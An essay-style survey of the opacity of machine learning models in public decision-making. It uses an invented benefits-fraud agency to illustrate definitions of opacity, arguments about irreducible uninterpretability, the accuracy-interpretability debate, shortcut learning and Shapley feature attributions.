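# Opacity of complex models: diagnosing mechanisms, justifying decisions and relying on trust in governance

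## What opacity is, and for whom a system is opaque

Opacity is a relation between a system and a person. A system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements of its process that matter for judging its output. Philosophers of science developed the idea for computer simulations. Researchers now apply it mostly to machine learning, where a training procedure fits a model's rules to data instead of a programmer writing them. Public bodies and companies use such models in decisions about people, so it matters who can understand them and how well.

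The following example and its figures are invented. A benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. Programmers have turned the written eligibility rules into code, which checks each claim first. A language model, trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, extracts dates, employers and amounts from the letters that claimants upload. A risk score, learned from the agency's past investigations, then ranks the claims, and the agency flags the top 5,000. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim and decides whether to investigate. The rules, the language model, the risk score and the caseworker's review are the components of the decision system.

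Of the 5,000 flagged claims, 1,500 are fraudulent. The score therefore catches 75% of the frauds and misses 500. The other 3,500 flags, seven in every ten, fall on honest people, who make up about 3.6% of the 98,000 honest claimants. (A real agency would not know how many frauds it had missed.)

What each person can know about this system varies a good deal:

| Component | Claimant | Caseworker | Developer | Auditor |
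|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Can read the law, not the code | Knows them from daily use | Can read the code | Can read the code, given access |
| Language model | Opaque; may not know it exists | Sees the extracted facts only | Opaque; an outside firm trained it | Opaque |
| Risk score | Opaque | Sees a number | Knows how training worked, not why this claim scored high | Same as the developer, given access |
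| Caseworker's review | Opaque unless the caseworker gives reasons | Knows their own reasons, as far as people do | Opaque | Sees the case notes |

So "is the system opaque?" has no answer until someone names a component and a person.

### The definition and its repairs

Most later writers start from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know every "epistemically relevant" element of it at t. Because the definition is relative to an agent and a time, a process may stop being opaque to the developer once she learns the elements she was missing, while it stays opaque to the claimant. The definition is strict, since one missing element is enough to make a process opaque, though Humphreys remarks in a footnote that readers can easily construct partial and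 full versions.

His stronger notion is essential opacity, where X's own nature makes the knowledge impossible. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because "no human can examine and justify every element" of them. Suppose the agency's language model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. To produce one word fragment, the computer performs roughly one multiplication per parameter. A person who did one multiplication a second, without sleep, would need about 220 years to produce that fragment.

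Humphreys said only that the relevant elements depend on the kind of process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, try to specify them by treating the process as a justification, an argument from premises to a result, whose steps are the relevant elements. They divide "knowing" the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them. A justification is surveyable if it has finite length and the person can check it in finite time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits can write a "hello world" program in machine code and justify each step of its execution, so that process is not opaque to her. Durán and Formanek's final wording requires both failures for opacity (no access *and* no survey), but their argument treats either one as enough. The argument must be right here, since an auditor who has all 7 billion parameters of a model has access and still cannot do the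 checking.

Durán and Formanek give "impossible" its common-sense meaning in essential opacity, which is impossible for a human being with finite time, space and mental capacity. If the word meant logically impossible, essential opacity would hardly apply to anything, because there is no contradiction in a person doing 7 billion multiplications.

The risk score is a harder case for them. Suppose it comes from a random forest, a model that averages the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no comparisons. With 500 trees and 20 comparisons in each, scoring one claim takes 10,000 comparisons. At five seconds per comparison, a clerk could check them all in about fourteen hours, or two working days, so this one score is not essentially opaque by the survey test. But after confirming the score, the clerk would probably still have no idea why the claim got it.

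Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues for this sort of reason that checking by hand is too narrow a standard. He also finds a dilemma in Humphreys's original definition. If the process is described coarsely, it has few elements and people can know them, but if it is described finely, it is doubtful that each tiny calculation is relevant. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the agency better, because a flagged claimant wants to know why she was flagged, and a certificate that the arithmetic was correct would not explain that. It is less precise, however, because it sets no threshold for "difficult".

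A person may not understand why an outcome arises because they don't see how the model operates or because they don't see what it represents, a distinction Greif takes up in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. The developer might discover that frequent changes of address raise the score but still not know whether the model is detecting fraud, homelessness, or people leaving violent partners.

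### Secrecy, skill and scale

A claimant who asks why the agency flagged her may get no answer for different reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between the scale at which a model works and the scale of human reasoning. The agency keeps the score's inputs secret so that fraudsters cannot work around them, and publishing the inputs would end that secrecy. A claimant who cannot read code would still need an expert to help her. Neither publication nor an expert would remove the mismatch, which Burrell says arises because machine learning optimises over a very large number of dimensions at once and people do not reason that way.

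Secrecy and complexity are different causes of opacity, though they are easy to confuse from outside because both leave the claimant without an explanation. The agency could keep secret a two-line savings rule that any clerk could apply. It could also publish every parameter of the language model, and the public would understand the model little better than before. A rough test is to imagine full disclosure to a competent expert with plenty of time. Whatever she now understands was secret or required skill, and whatever she still can't understand is complex. The difference matters for governance because somebody chose the secrecy, and a court or legislature can reverse that choice. Whether complexity is also a choice, because a simpler model would have been adequate, is a separate dispute.

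Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, sorts cases by who lacks the knowledge. In shallow opacity, the affected person does not know how the system reached its output, but the institution could find out if it wanted to. For example, the agency stops a payment because of the savings rule, but its letter mentions only "an automated check". In standard opacity, as with the risk score, the analysts do not know either. In deep opacity, the analysts *cannot possibly* know.

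Müller's argument for "deep" opacity concerns data, not the workings of a model. Suppose a claimant asks whether her file reveals anything about her health. The agency can tell her what its present methods extract, but not what a future method might extract or what someone could learn by combining the file with pharmacy records. Replacing the risk score with a one-line formula would not change this. Müller mentions a partial solution, differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to a database's answers so that no combination of queries exposes an individual. This could protect the agency's published statistics, but it is less help with the named case files that the agency has to keep.

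The line between standard and deep opacity is blurry. Müller describes standard opacity in one place as a limit on what experts can know "even after research", but elsewhere allows that an expert may overcome it. Essential opacity, in Humphreys's sense, can therefore be either standard or deep.

### Algorithm, code and run

Burrell and Müller focus mostly on to whom a system is opaque and why. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and considers what a skilled person might still not know. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data used. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

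Code can differ from the algorithm it is meant to implement. Everyone may know that the agency's written rules end a claim when savings are *above* a limit, but a programmer may have typed "at or above". Knowing the algorithm will not reveal the error. Creel describes a real case from cosmology, in which scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that the field had not known about.

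For a learned model, functional transparency can concern either the learning algorithm or the decision procedure it produced. The developer knows the algorithm but does not know the decision procedure in any form she can use.

Run transparency matters when the fault lies in the data. If the language model misread a blurred date on one payslip, only a record of that run will show it. Creel also treats biased inputs as a matter of run transparency, because scores that predict reoffending from arrest records reproduce the racial skew in who gets arrested, and neither the algorithm nor the code will show that. The agency's score could reproduce the habits of earlier investigators in the same way. An auditor looking for a miscoded rule and a claimant disputing one flag therefore need different kinds of transparency, and an agency could provide one and withhold the other.

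### Unpredictable, unreliable, opaque

The developer can understand very little of the model and still predict the risk score of any claim by running a copy. Conversely, if the agency drew 100 extra claims for inspection by public lottery, nobody could name the claims in advance, even with complete knowledge of the procedure. Creel notes that for some programs, nobody can predict the output without completing the computation, however well they know the code.

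Opacity is also distinct from unreliability. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes benefits platforms in Florida, Texas and California that ran on hand-written rules. They typically failed because programmers coded the rules incorrectly or distorted the policy behind them. The platforms were unreliable even though a competent reader with access to the code could in principle have found such faults. Conversely, Durán and Formanek hold that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque process if they have good grounds for thinking it reliable. Their argument is about simulations. A decision about a person also raises the question of the reasons for it, which reliability may not settle.

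Opacity makes unreliability harder to diagnose. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, borrows the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of errors into miscalculations, unsuitable methods and changes in the environment. If the agency's flags suddenly got worse in March, the right repair would depend on the cause, but the developer might not be able to tell whether a software update had broken a calculation, the model had never suited part-time workers, or fraudsters had changed their habits.

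### Five types of system

Much writing on government use of "AI" never makes clear what kind of system it is about. Rystrøm and colleagues examined highly cited papers in public administration and digital government and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, and 41% drew conclusions too broad for the system they studied. To address this, they propose a typology that separates two systems only where the technical difference changes what they mean for public values such as accountability or procedural justice.

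| Type | What sets it apart | Example | In the invented agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the rules | Florida's ACCESS benefits platform | Eligibility rules |
| Glass-box | Training derives the rules from data, and experts can inspect them | Allegheny County's child-welfare screening score | None |
| Black-box | Even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the learned rules | Amazon's abandoned CV screener | Risk score |
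| General-purpose | Broad training first, adaptation to the task afterwards | New York City's MyCity chatbot | Language model |
| Agentic | The system pursues goals and acts over many steps | Estonia's Bürokratt, as planned | None |

When a model learns its weights from data, no one can explain what a particular weight was meant to do, as the drafter of a savings limit could explain the limit to an official. Auditors can still see which variables raise the Allegheny score, because it comes from a logistic regression, a formula that gives each variable a coefficient.

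Past the second boundary, auditors have to test how the system behaves because they can no longer learn enough by reading it. Amazon's screening system, for example, penalised job applications that referred to women's colleges, and no single rule contained the bias.

General-purpose systems are a subset of black-box systems, and they differ mainly in who controls them. An outside provider often trains the system and holds the data, so secrecy adds to the opacity caused by complexity, and the agency may be tempted to accept the provider's tests instead of running its own. New York launched its MyCity chatbot without testing it enough on local law, and the chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Agentic systems, usually built from general-purpose ones, require scrutiny of a course of action rather than a single output. If the agency let the language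 model decide which employers and banks to ask for records, it would have an agentic system, and someone would have to monitor the process while it ran.

The order of the types in the table is not a ranking by opacity. Rystrøm and colleagues note that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules, or a regression with thousands of variables, can also exceed what a person can follow. The types also describe what experts can inspect, which may differ from what the people affected can see. A family in Allegheny County that has never seen the coefficients is in much the same position as the agency's claimant in the random forest example, except that somebody could show the family how the score was produced.

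## Why some components resist interpretation

If the agency published everything it holds, a competent reader could follow the eligibility rules but could not understand the language model. There are several arguments that no amount of further effort would help her. They start from different premises, and some of them support much weaker conclusions than people draw from them.

### Size

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Suppose a model's output depends on many quantities, and the effect of each one depends on the values of the others. Then an explanation that leaves out a quantity, or describes it on its own, will get some outputs wrong. So a faithful explanation of the whole model has to be long.

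Nearly all possible models that answer yes or no based on 20 yes-or-no facts about a claim have no exact one-page description. The facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways (about a million), and a model can give either answer for each combination, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ possible models. A page of text holds roughly 24,000 bits, which is enough to distinguish at most 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰ of them.

However, training doesn't pick models at random, and some possible models are simple. For example, "Flag everyone whose savings exceed the limit" fits on one line. Whether the agency's language model has an exact description much shorter than its 7 billion parameters is an empirical question that counting possible models can't settle. The argument is also about the model as a whole, so a single decision may have a short, faithful explanation even if the model doesn't.

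In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) accepts the basic point and uses it to criticize the people who deploy opaque models. She objects to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. If such an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it is right 90% of the time, 500 of the agency's 5,000 flagged claimants could receive a false account of why the agency flagged them.

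### Representation

A neural network, the kind of model used in language models and most image recognition systems, passes numbers through layers of simple units. Nobody assigns meanings to these units. After training, one feature of the input may be spread over many units, each unit may take part in many features, and some features may match no human concept. An explanation for people fails where it cannot translate these features into concepts they have. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) relies on this argument. It takes the idea of "opacity of representation", which concerns internal states such as weights and activations, from the philosopher Boge and treats it as the core of the opacity that cannot be removed.

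A feature that is merely spread across several units can still be found by combining their values. Suppose that in a toy network, a date in a letter sets units A and B both to 1, while an amount of money sets A to 1 and B to −1. Dates and money look the same in unit A, but adding the two units gives 2 for a date and 0 for money. Current methods for reading a model's internals search for combinations like this one.

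The mismatch between model features and human concepts is a more serious problem. Rudin retells a case in which a neural network for reading x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and had no medical content. Its builders hadn't anticipated this feature, but anyone could understand it once they noticed it. A feature with no human counterpart would be worse. Still, people can learn new concepts, as radiologists do, and the argument doesn't show which features would stay out of reach. It describes a present difficulty well but gives only weak grounds for thinking it permanent.

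### Computation

Even if a short, faithful explanation exists, finding it may take too long. Complexity theorists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a problem is easy, doubling its size multiplies the work by no more than some fixed factor. Nobody knows a method that keeps growth this slow in the worst case for NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

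Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this theory to questions that a person might ask about a decision. They compared decision trees, linear models (which add up weighted facts and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers:

| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
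|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle it, whatever the other facts are? | Easy | Easy | About as hard as NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Harder still |
| How many of the files that share these facts would the model accept? | Easy | Hard exactly, easy approximately | Hard even approximately |

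An invented points table shows why linear models are easy to interpret. An agency flags a claim at 8 points, giving 5 for a recent change of address, 4 for cash wages and 3 for a late form. A claimant with all three has 12 points. Removing the largest item leaves 7, so one change would clear her. The address and wages total 9, so those two facts are enough to flag her whether or not the form was late. Sorting the items by size is enough to find the fewest changes that would clear her and the fewest facts that settle the flag, even with a thousand items.

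Sorting doesn't work for a neural network, because the effect of cash wages may depend on everything else in the file. The obvious way to confirm that certain facts are enough to decide whether a file is flagged is to try every combination of the remaining facts. With 60 remaining yes-or-no facts, a computer testing a million combinations a second would need about 36,500 years. Deeper networks are probably even harder to explain. Barceló and colleagues show, for one restricted class of networks and under an unproven but plausible assumption, that finding the smallest change that would reverse a decision is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

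The table shows that finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is NP-complete even for a decision tree, the textbook example of a model that people can read. So computational difficulty is not the same as opacity, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study the mechanism of a model, meaning the internal parts and steps that produce its output. A circuit is a subset of a network's units. It is sufficient for some behaviour if it still produces that behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. Finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for a single input and even harder for all inputs at once. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. Accepting a circuit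 that is nearly the smallest doesn't remove it either, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient versions of all five kinds of approximation they consider.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify a type of circuit that is easier to find, the quasi-minimal circuit. It reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be necessary, but it may also contain any number of superfluous units. One can be found by starting from the full network and switching off units one at a time until the output changes. The circuit from just before that change is quasi-minimal. They point out that a popular automated method for finding circuits works in much this way, by removing components whose loss makes little difference. They think this explains why the circuits researchers find often include unnecessary parts, and why a circuit can match the model on the test examples but diverge from it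 elsewhere.

The theorems prove only a limited amount about the agency's language model because they concern the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no fast method works for *every* network, but the networks people actually train might have a structure that makes the problems easier. Adolfi and colleagues allow this, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. Engineers routinely solve NP-complete problems with software that does well on typical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using it for the single-input problems. Small cases are easy regardless, since 12 yes-or-no facts have only 4,096 combinations. The circuit theorems are about plain multilayer networks, but language models contain such networks, so the theorems are also relevant to finding circuits in language models.

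The results are a good reason to distrust anyone who promises the smallest faithful explanation for any model on demand, but they don't show that nobody could find an explanation for a particular output of a particular model.

### Tasks with no known rule

An interpretable model is one whose working a competent person can follow from input to output. It needs inputs that mean something to people and a rule stated in terms of those inputs. For some tasks, people can't state such a rule. If a claimant writes, "I finished at Hadley's the Friday before Easter, but they kept me on for odd shifts," a clerk can work out roughly when the job ended. But she can't explain how she does it in enough detail for a programmer to write code that would handle the next letter, which will be unusual in a different way. Similarly, a scan arrives as pixels, and nobody knows how to write down the rule that leads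 from pixels to a diagnosis.

Wood and Rebera (2026) make the related argument, in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, that some human capacities resist codification, because otherwise engineers could, and probably would, have coded them into machines. Language models complicate that inference, since they read letters tolerably well without anyone having codified how. But this supports the argument from the task, because if a system can learn a skill from examples without anyone stating a rule, its makers can still have no rule to show.

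A rule may exist even if nobody knows it. Rudin thinks that even in computer vision, designers can build some forms of interpretability into a model without losing accuracy, and she suggests case-based reasoning for complex domains. Such a model supports its answer with similar past cases. That would help, but the reader might still have to accept the model's learned measure of similarity.

Of the four arguments, I expect this one to matter most to an agency choosing software, because it explains why there is no simpler product to buy.

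### The case that opacity is a choice

The arguments above are much weaker when the data is a table of named facts such as age, income and number of past claims. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She reports that with structured data and meaningful variables, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models, such as random forests and neural networks, and much simpler ones, such as logistic regression and short lists of rules.

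Restricting the choice to interpretable models cannot improve the best possible fit to a fixed dataset, but Rudin argues that real datasets are not fixed. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the data included free-text repair notes and cable records going back to the 1890s. On any one version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Performance improved far more when the team used interpretable results to correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models, which use few variables.

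Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions, which draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A longer questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

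This example is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is secret but not especially complex. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests an interpretable model. We can therefore learn little about neural networks from the fact that a short public list matched a long private one. Her more relevant evidence is that standard and interpretable machine learning methods seem to predict reoffending about equally well across many definitions of it and types of crime.

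Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, empirically tested the supposed trade-off between accuracy and explainability for machine learning in public policy. They observed no direct trade-off, which counts against the common view, found for example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, that policymakers must often give up some of one to get the other. But they also did not find interpretable models more explainable, which fits poorly with Rudin's view. A busy caseworker does not always follow a model that a competent person could, so an operator who replaces a forest with a rule list should probably check that the staff understand the rule list.

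Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody decided that the system was fit for a purpose and must have had reasons for thinking so. Outsiders can ask what its makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and why, and what tests it passed. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll grants that the mechanisms of learned models are generally hard to understand, but he regards complexity as a choice and notes that complex aviation systems still come with robust safety guarantees. He considers it malpractice for operators to apply learning methods to data without asking what the results should capture, and thinks that calling the system inscrutable only excuses them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, agree that people often overstate technical opacity, since an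 operator can disclose the characteristics of the training data and the main design parameters of even the most opaque model.

I think Kroll is right about what operators owe, but he is mostly answering a different question. The agency's design documents could explain why it uses a risk score and how well the score performs, but not why the score put one woman's claim in the top 5,000. Kroll can accept this because he doubts that explaining individual outputs is the right remedy, so his view is compatible with essential opacity. His view fits general-purpose models less well than the systems he had in mind in 2018. An outside firm trained the agency's language model for no particular purpose, so the agency can account for its own tests and its decision to use the model on letters, but not for most of the model's design.

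### Two components, two answers

The risk score is the kind of component that Rudin has in mind. Its inputs are mostly named facts in a table, so the agency could train a points table on the same past investigations and compare the two. In the invented figures, the forest flags 5,000 claims and catches 1,500 of the 2,000 frauds. Suppose the points table also flags 5,000 and catches 1,480. Replacing the forest would then mean missing 20 more frauds and flagging 20 more honest people a year. But anyone could see that the points table gave, say, four points for living in a particular district, and ask whether this reflected fraud or the habits of past investigators. If the points table caught only 1,300, the agency would face a serious trade-off between accuracy and transparency. Rudin's experience suggests a result closer to 1,480, but the agency would have to run the comparison to find out.

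The document reader is different because hand-written patterns could pull dates from standard payslips but would fail on letters like the one about Hadley's. The realistic alternative to an opaque reader is a person. If each of the 100,000 claims came with one letter that took three minutes to read, the work would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time clerks. The agency could also replace the letters with a form that has a box for each date, which would leave very little for a reader to do. The reader's opacity is therefore hard to avoid only if the agency keeps collecting dates from letters.

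The component that extracts dates is harder to replace than the one that scores risk, but its output is easier to check, which partly compensates. A caseworker can compare an extracted date with the letter in a few seconds, without knowing anything about the model. Nothing in the file lets her check a risk score in the same way.

### Reducing opacity, bounding it, and knowing what is left

Herrera and Calderón accept that some opacity will remain and propose a procedure for managing it. The operator first reduces accidental opacity, then sets bounds on the irreducible part, and finally delegates trust to institutions that oversee the system. The later discussion of governance covers this last step.

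Accidental opacity comes from avoidable causes such as poor interfaces, missing documentation and institutional secrecy. The remedies are to test the interface on users, write documentation in plain language and plan for clarity from the start of the design. In one illustration, a welfare agency sends out automated rejections without reasons. An audit finds unclear language, missing documents and no way to appeal, and the agency responds by giving specific reasons for each denial, citing the rules and providing a route for appeals. The invented agency could likewise improve its letter about "an automated check" by adding one sentence that names the savings rule.

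Bounding applies to models that even experts cannot interpret. The operator uses approximate explanation tools, states the conditions under which the model is valid, and documents what the tools cannot explain and which safeguards apply there. Herrera and Calderón give the example of a hospital that restricts a radiology model's autonomous use, records each diagnostic decision and lets patients consult a human expert. The agency might limit the document reader to typed letters in languages it has tested, send blurred scans to a person, and require a caseworker to see the original before any extracted fact is used to end a claim. If an audit or repeated complaints reveal a problem, the operator returns to an earlier step.

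The weak point between these two steps is that Herrera and Calderón assign opacity to the irreducible part according to the type of model, with deep learning as the main case, but offer no test for whether the task needed that type of model. The later paper *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* (Herrera, Gama and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats opacity as a structural feature of complex models that can persist even when the system is deterministic and fully specified. Even if that is true of the model, the operator may not have needed it. None of the practices they list for reducing opacity explicitly requires anyone to try an interpretable alternative, so the agency could document its random forest better in the first step and then class the remaining opacity as "irreducible" in the second.

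Rudin's policy proposals would fill this gap. The stronger one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her rule as a requirement that the deployer prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It adds that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

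That is a very demanding standard, since a full proof would have to cover every interpretable model that anyone might design, including models built on variables that nobody has thought of yet. Proofs about a narrower class are possible. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The search is computationally hard in general, yet CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute and certified that no other list did better by this measure. The agency could get a similar certificate for rule lists built from its own variables. It would learn nothing from this about points tables, or about a rule list with better variables.

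Under Rudin's weaker proposal, operators would only have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This test seems more workable. It shows what the operator tried and how much accuracy the opaque model adds, though it can't prove that the remaining opacity is irreducible. Because opacity is relative to a time as well as a person, the operator should also date the finding. The agency might record that hand-written patterns misread a third of its test letters this year, and run the comparison again before it renews the contract.

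## What behaviour and feature attributions reveal about a mechanism

An operator that keeps an opaque component will eventually have to find out why it went wrong. Suppose the invented benefits agency notices that seasonal workers make up a surprisingly large share of the 3,500 honest people it flags each year. A diagnosis has to establish that there is a fault rather than chance variation, where in the decision system the fault lies, which other cases it affects, and what change would remove it.

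Meeting one of these demands does not meet the others. The agency could confirm the fault by counting flags, but it couldn't tell from the count whether the language model misreads letters about irregular work, gaps between jobs raise the risk score, or past investigators singled out seasonal workers and the score reproduces that pattern. Each cause needs a different repair and harms different people. For example, if the language model misreads letters, some claimants may have wrong dates on file even though they were never flagged.

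Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* also treats whether a dependence extracted from a model is faithful to the model and whether it holds in the world as separate questions. The agency's score may rise with gaps between jobs even if those gaps have nothing to do with fraud.

### What tests of behaviour leave open

Developers usually test a model by holding back some of the data during training and measuring how well the model predicts it. A project in the mid-1990s did this with models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing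 scores 0.5.)

The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained this rule in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the prediction to send asthmatic patients home, they would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

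Testing on held-out data could not reveal this fault. The asthmatic patients in that data had also gone to intensive care, so a model that scored them as low risk would look accurate.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. They dropped the networks anyway because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment and so looked safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

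Their caution seems to have been justified. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a readable model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, each described by 46 features. The model adds up one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features, and its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846. The readable model showed the asthma pattern again and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract about this work, says the speakers believe the old neural network had learned the chest-pain pattern as well.

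The 1990s researchers could perhaps have found this out without examining the network's internals. They could have taken a sample of patient files, changed one of the 46 named features at a time, and recorded how the predicted risk changed. But an effect may appear only when features change together, and 46 features form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. A doctor would also have had to judge which effects were faults.

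This kind of test is harder to plan when the inputs are pixels. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) describes neural networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest x-rays, following the approach of several recent publications. The positive images came from a collection of 408 x-rays from journal figures and websites, and the negative images came from a repository of 112,120 x-rays from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on x-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

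DeGrave and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that predicts the answer in its training data but is unrelated to the disease. For example, x-rays carry small markers showing which side of the body is which, and their style differed between the two sources. Because the drop in performance alone did not establish shortcut learning, they tried simpler models, and then counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop persisted both times, which made other explanations less likely.

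Even a good result in Valencia would not have shown that the networks were detecting the disease. The positioning of patients differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "detectives", models that each test for a particular shortcut, such as a difference in image sharpness. If a detective can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the data contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset from computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method locates a fault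 well, but only if somebody thought to build the right detective. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that collecting more data does not necessarily fix the fault. A model trained on more images with the same mismatched markers would presumably learn the same shortcut.

Shortcuts are one reason a good test score can mislead. Another is underspecification, which means that the data and the accuracy target do not determine which model training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes models that are equally accurate on held-out data but behave differently in new settings.

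Suppose the invented agency's developer trains the random forest twice, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. Each forest flags 5,000 past claims and catches 1,500 frauds. In the past data, people who had moved home had usually changed jobs too, so one forest came to rely on addresses and the other on jobs. Then the city demolishes a housing estate, and 1,000 honest claimants with steady jobs have to move. The forest that relies on addresses flags 300 of them, and the other flags 40. The agency could not have predicted this difference from the accuracy figures, which were identical.

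### Shapley attribution, step by step

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. It is a post hoc explanation that seems to give some indication of what the model relied on, which an accuracy figure does not. SHAP, one of the most common methods, uses Shapley values from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members.

The calculation of Shapley values for one claim starts with none of its features and adds them all one at a time, recording how much each addition changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, then averages the changes for each feature.

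Suppose a claim has two notable features: a recent change of address (A) and cash wages (B). Here are the scores that two invented models would give it:

| Features present | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A alone | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B alone | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In Model 1, adding A first raises the score by 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10, while adding A after B raises it by 0.45, from 0.15 to 0.60. A's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.25. For B, the changes are 0.10 and 0.50, so its Shapley value is 0.30. In Model 2, adding A raises the score by 0.25 and adding B raises it by 0.30, in either order. The Shapley values are therefore the same in both models, and they add up to 0.55, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

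Suppose the agency flags any claim that scores 0.30 or more, and the claimant proves that she never moved. Without A, she scores 0.15 on Model 1 and is no longer flagged, but she scores 0.35 on Model 2 and still is. If she had disproved the cash wages instead, she would have scored 0.10 on Model 1 and exactly 0.30 on Model 2, so again she would have avoided the flag only under Model 1.

The attributions are the same because they average away the difference between the models. Model 2 adds the two features' effects together. In Model 1, most of the score comes from the combination, since the features raise it by 0.05 and 0.10 separately but by 0.55 together. The four scores are enough to tell the models apart. Shapley values are calculated entirely from such scores, so they cannot contain more information about the model, and here they contain less.

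For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out *i*, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With seven features there are 128 sets to score. With 20 there are over a million, so software usually works from a sample.

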